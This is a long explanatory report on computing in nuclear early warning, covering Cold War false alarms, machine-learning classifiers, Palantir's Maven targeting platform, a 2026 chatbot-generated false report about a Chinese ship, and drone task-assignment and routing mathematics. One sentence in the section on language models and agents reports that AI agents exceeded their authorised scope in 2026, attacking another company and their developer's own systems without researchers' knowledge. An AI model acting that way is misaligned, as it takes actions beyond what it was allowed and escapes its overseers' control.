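At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the war room's display showed submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

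To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent the messages changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display showing what the other command posts were receiving.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that some bomber crews started their engines again.

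NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is far short of ordering an attack but is still a military action that Soviet forces might have seen. GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 computer failures preventable, but expected sensors to keep producing false signs of launches because no design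 can cover every exception. In 1985, GAO found that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

### 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow. The computer automatically sent the alarm to his superiors, and it apparently reached the General Staff. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators watching the satellite's images could not see a launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

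Podvig lists the reasons Petrov later gave. He thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension between the two countries, and he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before. According to Russia Matters, he also considered that the ground radars showed no attack. That was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would have taken several minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

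A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer a more detailed explanation, which is their guess based on the satellite's position. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The thin air above such clouds would have absorbed little of this light.

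If this explanation is right, all five reported launches were sunlight reflected off clouds, so each extra report made the attack look more certain without adding independent evidence. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently started using a satellite in geostationary orbit to view the missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could no longer cause false alarms in both views at once.

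Podvig now thinks the usual story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war somewhat exaggerates the danger, although the 2000 article he co-wrote called the incident "all but disastrous". He sees no evidence that the higher command centres were about to accept the alarm as real. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command, and after that the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. His account of the procedure is persuasive, but he notes that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

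### 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the most likely cause of the alarm is that the radar's operators never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than any that had flown from the site before. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

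It is less clear what stopped the alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* credits warning satellites, which showed no sign of a massive attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders and authorising a launch. The Nuclear Museum accepts his account and thinks the terminal probably showed him that no full-scale attack was under way. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the terminal to him a day later. No account says he sent the preliminary command.

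### What machine learning changes

Machine-learning classifiers are subject to the same trade-off and base rate as older software, and they also have some problems of their own. Concerns about using them in warning networks are mostly inferences from how such models work and from earlier false alarms, not results from tests of the networks themselves.

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a blog post for a US arms-control group, Higgins (2025) warns that AI could fail in a real nuclear conflict because there are no data from past ones to train on. Developers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and conventional wars. But a test usually involves one missile or a few, from a known site and often with advance notice. A surprise attack could involve hundreds of missiles, along with jamming and attacks on the sensors themselves.

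Developers can fill the gap in their training data with simulated attacks. But if every attack in the data is simulated and every harmless event is a real recording, a model can score well by learning to recognise simulations. It might then miss a real attack that lacks the simulator's quirks, and it might be most confident in its false alarms when a simulation is mistaken for real data. In 1979, NORAD's staff were at first unable to distinguish a test scenario from an attack, and a classifier trained on such scenarios would probably have labelled it an attack with very high confidence.

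Even a model trained on real data can make errors when it meets conditions that differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. In October 1960, a new US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The 1983 alarm came at the first autumn equinox after the Soviet satellite system formally entered service. Neither system learned from data, but both failed in conditions their designers had not prepared them for. A learned model has the same weakness, and engineers cannot search it for a missing rule about the moon or sunlight.

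A model's confidence scores can also mislead. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives an event a 99 per cent chance of being an attack. Even if that score is accurate for the training data, it holds only when half of all events are attacks. In the earlier example, with one attack for every 36.5 million harmless events, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1 in 370,000. Engineers can correct the score, but only if they can estimate how likely an attack is. The correction also does not help with unfamiliar events. Many classifiers must assign every event to a category from their training, so they may give a high score to something that belongs to none of them.

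An adversary may try to deceive the sensors, either to hide a launch or to imitate one. Rule-based software can be fooled too, but a learned model may rely on features its developers do not know about, which makes it harder for them to predict what might fool it. Intruders could also bypass the sensors and feed false data into the network, a risk that bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* raises.

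In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's picture with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. If a model merged satellite and radar data, staff could lose that check, and a second sensor would help much less than the 73 per cent in the example implies. FORGE faces the same risk. Higgins recommends using several models trained on different data and ensuring that decision-makers can always check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources. Using different training data would help less if all the data came from the same simulator.

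A more reliable system might make staff less suspicious of its alarms. Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was poor. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. Staff who have seen a system work correctly for years may be more willing to accept its output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

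### The case that better classification reduces false alarms

Machine learning could still reduce false alarms, because they come from misreading harmless events, which are plentiful in the training data even though attacks are scarce. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of recordings of natural phenomena that could confuse a warning satellite. A model trained on such recordings could learn what sunlit clouds look like in every season and from every viewing angle. In the base-rate example, reducing the false-positive rate tenfold would lengthen the average time between false alarms from 2.7 years to 27. Only 2.6 per cent of alarms would be real, but the staff would face far fewer dangerous situations.

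Better classification might have prevented the 1983 alarm. It would have done little about the chip failure in 1980, because the satellites and radars had correctly detected no attack and the error arose after their data had been analysed. A model that checked NORAD's messages against the sensor data might have caught that fault, but so would a simple comparison, and NORAD and Strategic Air Command introduced one. In 1995, a model might have recognised the research rocket if it had been trained on data from that type, but getting Norway's notice of the launch to the radar crew would have been easier.

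Evidence that AI lowers false alarms is harder to find. *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025) does not support its conclusion that AI greatly reduces false positives in missile defence. It compares simulated defences with and without AI, using error rates that Rahman assumed rather than measured. The assumed false-positive rate was 0.5 with AI and 0.15 without. A summary table swaps the labels for false positives and false negatives, which changes the false-positive rates to 0.2 with AI and 0.1 without. The AI system raises more false alarms in both versions, but the reported statistical test shows far fewer with AI.

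The test's extremely small p-value shows only that two sets of computer-generated numbers differ, so it is not evidence about real systems. The assumed rates are also far too high for nuclear warning. With 100 harmless events a day, a false-positive rate of 0.5 would produce 50 daily false alarms.

A convincing test would run the old and new software, set to the same detection rate, on the same recordings of harmless events and real launches, and count the false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, developers would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. At 100 events a day, collecting that many would take more than eight years. Archived recordings would make the test much quicker, but many come from older satellites in other orbits, so a good result might not carry over to the new low-orbit network.

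## How software combines intelligence for commanders

A warning network only has to detect whether an attack is under way, but commanders also need to know where an enemy keeps its launchers, what a building contains and which aircraft could reach it in time. Intelligence platforms help them answer these questions. The main US platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the system's parts in detail. The explainer draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, so many of its claims about performance come from people with a stake in the system.

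### From unwatched video to a shared map

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, so some of it went unreviewed. Satellites make the problem worse. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Project Maven had image-recognition software review the imagery before analysts did. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

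Analysts also spent time collecting the data. Sensors produced data in incompatible formats, and some analysts worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Computer-vision models search drone video and satellite images for possible targets, and Maven draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst then reviews the label.

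That review is necessary because real targets, like missile attacks, are rare, so most labels can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers, for example, a model that detects 95 of them and mislabels 2 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers draws 293 boxes, only 95 of which contain a launcher. An analyst can at least look at the picture inside the box, which is often enough to reject a mistake.

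All users share the same live map, so they do not have to reconcile different versions. Sharing one map also weakens the kind of cross-check that exposed NORAD's false attack warning in 1979. A wrong label reaches every headquarters at once, so seeing it at a second headquarters does not independently confirm it.

### From target to strike order

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drone or satellite cameras. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to require eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

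Maven is a decision-support system, because people validate the labels, choose the target and give the order. The handovers that Maven removes were slow, but they gave more people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment. Its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If the comparison is fair, the work took about a hundredth of the people. However, an exercise puts no real civilians at risk, and the published comparison does not include how often either cell chose the wrong target.

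### Language models and agents

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can question the software in plain English, upload documents for analysis, and build assistants that can access their organisation's data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says such models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Another tool helps staff with the slow legal process of working out which intelligence they may share with allies.

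An anonymous official at the same agency credits language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, and it does not measure accuracy.

According to CSIS, Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions so far, although the Pentagon ordered suppliers to remove it after a contract dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said replacing it was not easy because putting a model on classified networks takes work. Staff will also need to learn the new model's weaknesses, because it may answer the same question differently.

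Text is harder to check than a box on an image, because an analyst has to know which documents it came from, open them and see whether they support it. US intelligence agencies recognised this early. The Independent's *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI*, an Associated Press report from 2024, quotes the CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, comparing generative AI models to a "crazy, drunk friend" who has insights but also makes things up. He said analysts must be able to show with certainty where information comes from. By then, thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified data.

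The agencies persisted because the benefits could be large. In a 2019 project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, a contractor's AI found twice as many companies engaged in illegal or suspicious trade as people had without it.

Newer tools use AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database and then drafting a plan, without a fresh instruction for each. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on one such tool and on continuing concerns about how to govern software agents. The speed is an aim, not a measured result. It could help when a target is about to move and the available aircraft have changed. But checking the options would then become the slowest part of the process, and the person checking them would be under pressure to save time.

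The Hungarian article *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (444, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's civilian AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, attacking another company and then OpenAI's own systems without the researchers' knowledge. Military agents that use similar models could fail in a similar way, but the consequences would depend on their access. An agent that can only read databases and draft options could mislead a commander, while one that can send orders to other systems could act on its own mistake.

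### Spread through US and NATO commands

The Joint Staff and the US combatant commands, including Northern Command, use Maven. Northern Command defends the US homeland and shares a commander with NORAD. CSIS does not describe how each command uses the software, so its use at Northern Command does not show that Maven plays any part in nuclear warning.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS infers from this claimed growth rate that Maven now has about 80,000 users.

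On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a programme of record, or a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. He also gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office 30 days to assume all oversight. Since 2022, that office had managed the text functions and the licences while the geospatial agency produced the computer-vision models.

Feinberg wants Maven to support a larger plan to connect the sensors and commanders of every US military service and of US allies. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the larger plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking its progress.

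NATO (2026) announced that its own version of the software reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June and met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command. NATO's security board has separately approved it for the alliance's classified network, and the next step is to introduce it across subordinate headquarters. The software can work with different AI models, including those of France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta.

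The announcement covers technical delivery. It does not mean that every headquarters uses the system or that NATO has tested it in a war. In the one exercise it describes, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated the exercise's script and the opposing force's responses. That is useful for training staff but is little evidence of how well the software finds targets.

### The war with Iran

Maven had its largest known test in the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it. That average of one target every 86 seconds shows how much the system can handle once fighting starts. Staff did not necessarily review targets at that pace, because they can prepare a list long before a war begins.

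Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that US forces were using "every tool of AI" against Iran, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Claude was apparently one of those tools. CSIS cites reports that the military used Claude through Maven in Iran and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) also attributes Claude's use in both operations to media reports.

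The most specific claim is a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Futurism's *Moral Hazard*, that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran using intelligence that Claude had gathered. "Gathered" could mean that Claude proposed the targets, or only that it searched and summarised files about targets that people had already chosen. The published accounts make it likely that Claude was part of the intelligence work, but they do not show what it contributed to any particular strike.

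*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked user had also used Claude to help build software to identify and track US naval positions from public information. The user collected transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, satellite image queries and details of US personnel. Anthropic disrupted the activity, and Schuler does not report any attack based on the material. The case suggests that combining intelligence with AI no longer requires a platform on Maven's scale, at least for targets that leave traces in public data.

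### The school at Minab

Accounts of the US strike on a school at Minab, in southern Iran, disagree about the role of AI. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to an AI target-recognition error, apparently in this strike. The entry is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary, the summary describes the error only as reported, and the OECD does not treat such entries as its official view.

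The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the LA Times, describes another failure, in which the military missed a note saying that one of the AI-selected targets was a school. If this is correct, someone had already identified the building correctly, but the information either did not reach the people who approved the strike or did not influence them. A more accurate image-recognition model would not necessarily have helped, but a platform that showed the approving officer the note might have. Maven is meant to combine such records.

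The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operations against Iran, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the LA Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

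To judge the part that AI played, investigators would need to know whether software first proposed the school as a target or people took it from an older list. They would also need to know whether the note was in a database that the software searched and, if so, whether the software failed to retrieve it or a person overlooked it. On present evidence, AI helped to produce the target list, but the claim that an AI recognition error killed the children and staff has little support.

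In military practice, responsibility is clear even when there is uncertainty about the software. Defense News correspondent Katie Livingstone quotes Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, as saying that a commander will ultimately be responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer".

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and a chatbot had produced its central claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

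The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret government intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

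The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs on one step, reporting that the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of public and secret material. In that case, the analyst had the evidence and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot retrieved the material by itself, the analyst may never have seen all of it.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called it off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

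The table follows the error through each stage. Its last column suggests checks that would probably have caught the mistake earlier.

| Stage | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Require a link from each claim to its source document |
| Review | The analyst accepted the answer | Read the intelligence on the manifest |
| Drafting | AI turned the answer into a standard report | Label the conclusion as a chatbot's |
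| Circulation | The report spread through the military | Have a second analyst confirm the cargo |
| Planning | Commanders prepared boarding teams and sent up aircraft | Examine the original evidence before forces move |
| Final examination | Officials found the error and stopped the operation | This check worked |

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which closely retells CNN's report, does not explain why officials re-examined the evidence. The reason matters. If the military always does this before boarding a foreign ship, the last check was a working safeguard, though a late one, but if it happened only because one officer had doubts, the next false report might get through.

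The whole account comes from unnamed sources. Israel National News reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described the preparations to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story is credible because several sources agree on the main events, but no published document or named official confirms it.

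CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or exaggerated the significance of real industrial equipment. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a judgment about how China would have responded. The Maritime Executive makes the safer prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

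CNN also could not determine which chatbot the analyst used. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that the Pentagon had arrangements with several AI suppliers by then. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The episode is therefore not evidence against Maven, Claude or any other named product.

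### How a wrong answer gains authority

A language model generates text that is likely to follow from its input and training, so it can produce a fluent, specific answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. A cargo manifest is easy to misread in this way because pumps, metal tubes and electronics have both civilian and nuclear uses. During a war over Iran's nuclear programme, a question about a suspicious ship may already suggest the nuclear interpretation. Nobody has published the analyst's question, so this is only a possible explanation of the mistake. One of CNN's sources said that invented answers had also turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread.

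The next problem is lost provenance, meaning that readers can no longer trace a claim to its origin. Intelligence analysts normally separate what a source reported from what they infer. If a chatbot merges an intercept, a shipping website and its own inference into one paragraph without marking which is which, readers can't tell them apart. Secret sources can make this worse, because readers who trust an intercept may also trust a conclusion that it does not support.

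The second use of AI then put the claim into a standard report format, which Schuler writes apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence in a standard report, because until recently producing one took an analyst's time and training. A chatbot can now produce the same format without that work, so the format is no longer a sign of quality.

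Combining sources can also count one source several times. A news article and an intercepted conversation may both repeat the same rumour, and software that finds them separately may present them as agreement. In an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 ships of a certain kind carries nuclear components. Suppose also that a report of nuclear cargo is 20 times as likely for a ship that carries them as for one that does not. After three independent reports, the odds are:

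**1/999 × 20 × 20 × 20 ≈ 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%**

If all three reports repeat one original source, only the first multiplication is valid, and the probability is about 2 per cent. An analyst who misses the repetition would treat something very unlikely as almost certain.

No account describes this happening with the Chinese ship. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece that warns of it on a larger scale. If the CIA, the military and the State Department all use the same underlying models and overlapping data, their assessments may agree because they share an origin. The piece also gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system reduces the conflicting views of President Barack Obama's advisers on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts to a probability of 63.7 per cent, hiding their disagreement from the president.

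People make such errors without AI. In 1993, US officials accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Human analysts also miss connections that software can find, as the fentanyl project suggests. A fair comparison would need error rates for reports written with and without chatbots, and the accounts of the 2026 incident do not include them.

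AI most clearly changes the pace of intelligence work. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays complaints from US officials that AI pressures analysts to produce intelligence faster. It also relays complaints from several sources that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. Research summarised by Defense One (2026) also finds that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

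The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable. But several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. A common standard could require every AI-assisted report to identify the model's contribution and link each important claim to its source. Someone would still have to open the sources, which would use up some of the time the chatbot saved. The extra time is easiest to justify for reports that could lead to military action. In the case of the ship, a closer look at the evidence was enough to stop the operation.

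## How drone fleets divide tasks and choose routes

Intelligence platforms help a commander decide what to watch or attack. If the commander sends a drone fleet, software uses three separate calculations to turn that decision into instructions for each drone. Assignment determines which drone does which task. Routing determines the order in which each drone visits its sites and the path it flies between them. Collision avoidance keeps the drones from hitting one another.

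The mathematics of assignment and routing is older than modern drones, and delivery companies use it to plan van routes. It does not require machine learning, although learned models often supply inputs such as the position of a vehicle that a drone's camera has detected.

### Assigning drones to tasks

In the simplest case, there are as many drones as tasks and each drone does exactly one. Every pairing of a drone with a task has a cost, such as flying time or the risk of losing the drone. If cᵢⱼ is the cost of sending drone i to task j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 when drone i gets task j and 0 when it does not, the problem is to:

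**minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ**

**with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every drone i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j**

The first line adds up the costs of the chosen pairings. The second gives each drone one task and each task one drone.

Suppose three drones must watch three sites, with these flying times in minutes:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

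Repeatedly assigning the shortest remaining trip, which programmers call a greedy method, can miss the best plan. Here it sends drone 2 to A (3 minutes) and drone 3 to B (5), which leaves C to drone 1 (9), for a total of 17 minutes. The best plan sends drone 1 to B (6), drone 2 to A (3) and drone 3 to C (6), for a total of 15 minutes. It also gets a camera over the last site after 6 minutes instead of 9. The greedy method falls short because it doesn't account for how each choice affects the other drones. Sending drone 3 to B instead of C shortens its trip by one minute but lengthens drone 1's by three.

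Three drones have only six possible plans, so a person can check them all. Ten drones have about 3.6 million, and 20 have more than 2 billion billion. The Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, lets software find the best plan without checking each one. It relies on the fact that every plan uses exactly one number from each row and column, so subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column lowers every plan's total by that amount and leaves the best plan unchanged.

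In the example, the algorithm subtracts each row's smallest number (4, 3 and 5), then 1 from column C, which removes 13 minutes from every plan's total. Drones 1 and 2 now each have only one zero, both at site A, so no plan can give every drone a different site using only zeros. The algorithm subtracts 2 from both those drones' rows and adds 2 to column A, which removes another 2 minutes from every plan's total. The plan that sends drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C now uses only zeros. No number in the table is negative, so no plan can total less than the 15 minutes removed.

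The algorithm's work grows roughly with the cube of the fleet's size, so a fleet twice as large takes about eight times as long. An ordinary computer can still assign hundreds of drones in well under a second. The plan is the best one only for the costs in the table, and it may be a poor one if a headwind doubles drone 1's flying time. The costs also depend on human judgment, such as how many minutes saved would justify a higher chance of losing a drone.

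### Choosing routes

Routing is the same assignment problem, except that each drone can visit several sites in sequence, so the time and energy needed to reach a site depend on where the drone was before. Sites may also have time windows, meaning a drone must arrive between an earliest and a latest time, and each drone's whole route must fit within its battery life.

Suppose drone 3 cannot take off, and drones 1 and 2 must cover all three sites. Flying from A to B takes 5 minutes, from B to C 4 minutes and from A to C 6 minutes, in either direction. Ignoring the return flight and the time spent over each site, there are 24 possible plans. The best one changes as the commander adds requirements:

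| Requirements | Best plan | Total flying time | Last site reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total flying time | Drone 2 visits A, B and C; drone 1 stays behind | 12 minutes | Minute 12 |
| Also, no drone flies for more than 10 minutes | Drone 1 visits B, then C; drone 2 visits A | 13 minutes | Minute 10 |
| Also, a drone reaches C by minute 8 | Drone 1 visits A, then B; drone 2 visits C | 16 minutes | Minute 9 |

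The battery limit rules out using one drone, and the time window at C then changes every drone's task. The right aim may be to reach all the sites as soon as possible, rather than to minimise total flying time. Two drones can reach all three sites by minute 9 at the earliest. The plan that does this with the least flying sends drone 1 to B, and drone 2 to A and then C, for a total of 15 minutes in the air.

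The number of possible plans grows very quickly as sites and drones are added. For n sites and m drones, it is (n + m − 1)! / (m − 1)!, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Ten sites and three drones give about 240 million plans, which a computer could check in about a quarter of a second at a billion plans per second. With 20 sites and five drones, the same computer would need about 820,000 years.

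Good exact solvers skip most of that work. If part of a route is already longer than the best complete plan found so far, the solver discards every plan that begins that way. But routing is an NP-hard problem, and nobody has found an exact method for such problems that stays fast in the worst case as they grow. A solver may plan one 50-site mission quickly and take far too long on another of the same size.

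Large fleets therefore usually rely on heuristics, which are methods that find good plans without proving that they are the best. One common heuristic builds a rough plan by adding each site wherever it lengthens a route least. It then tries swapping sites between drones or reversing part of a route, and keeps any change that helps. A plan that is 5 per cent too long but ready in a second may be more useful than a perfect plan that is ready ten minutes later, when the target has moved.

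A drone can follow a route without being able to choose one. In October 2026, UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* reported that a ground robot had driven itself along 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre supply route in combat, while a person steered it for the other 1.4 kilometres. The robot navigated with a three-dimensional map from an earlier laser scan of the route, and an operator could change its route or speed. The mission used only one vehicle, so there were no tasks to divide, but the robot's regiment eventually wants a single dispatcher to supervise several.

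### Keeping drones apart

Two drones on good routes can still reach the same point at the same time. The simplest precaution is to give each drone its own altitude. A planner can also reserve each stretch of air for one drone at a time, much as railways reserve a section of track for one train. Both methods work only while the drones follow the plan, so many drones also check for possible collisions in flight.

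For that check, a drone compares its own position and velocity with a neighbour's. If **p** is the neighbour's relative position and **v** its relative velocity, the two will be closest after:

**t = −(p · v) / |v|²**

If two drones are on course to come too close, one or both change course. Two drones 200 metres apart, flying straight at each other at 20 metres a second each, would collide in five seconds. If a position report arrives one second late, the neighbour is already 20 metres from the reported position, so drones flying close together need frequent updates or their own cameras.

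A flock of starlings has no central controller, and its movement emerges from a few simple rules that every bird follows, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. In computer models of flocks, each member keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near the group. Such rules can keep drones in formation, but they do not determine which drone should attack which tank.

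### Central planners, auctions and learned policies

Some weapons coordinate through a fixed order of priority. When crews fire Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles in a salvo, the first missile attacks the most important target, the second the next most important, and so on. Russia's V2U drones do something similar with coloured wings, according to The Straits Times. A red drone might take the top target and an orange one the second, and if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the top target. The drones can coordinate this way by sight, but one that loses sight of the drone ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. A fixed order is also a greedy method, so it can produce the kind of waste seen in the 17-minute plan.

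A central planner is one computer that works out the tasks and routes for the whole fleet. It needs a radio link to each drone and up-to-date information on every task and every drone's position and battery. It can find the best assignment based on the scores it has for pairing each drone with each task. For routes, some solvers can also calculate how far the plan could be from the best one. But drones cannot get new plans if the planner fails or they lose contact with it.

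In an auction, the drones divide the tasks among themselves. A well-known example is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009. Each drone scores the tasks it could do and builds a list, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that would contribute most given those already in it, until the bundle is full. A drone can add a task only if its score, which serves as its bid, beats the highest bid it has received so far for that task.

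The drones then exchange lists of the highest bids and who made them. A drone that has been outbid on a task drops it, along with every task it added to its bundle afterwards, because it scored those later tasks as if it would be flying to the lost one. The drones repeat both steps until their lists agree.

In the original three-drone example, if each drone bids 10 minus its flying time and each bundle is limited to one site, drone 2 wins site A with a bid of 7 against drone 1's 6. Drone 3 wins B with 5 against drone 1's 4, and drone 1 gets C with a bid of 1. The auction produces the same assignment as the greedy plan, with a total score of 13. The highest possible score is 15.

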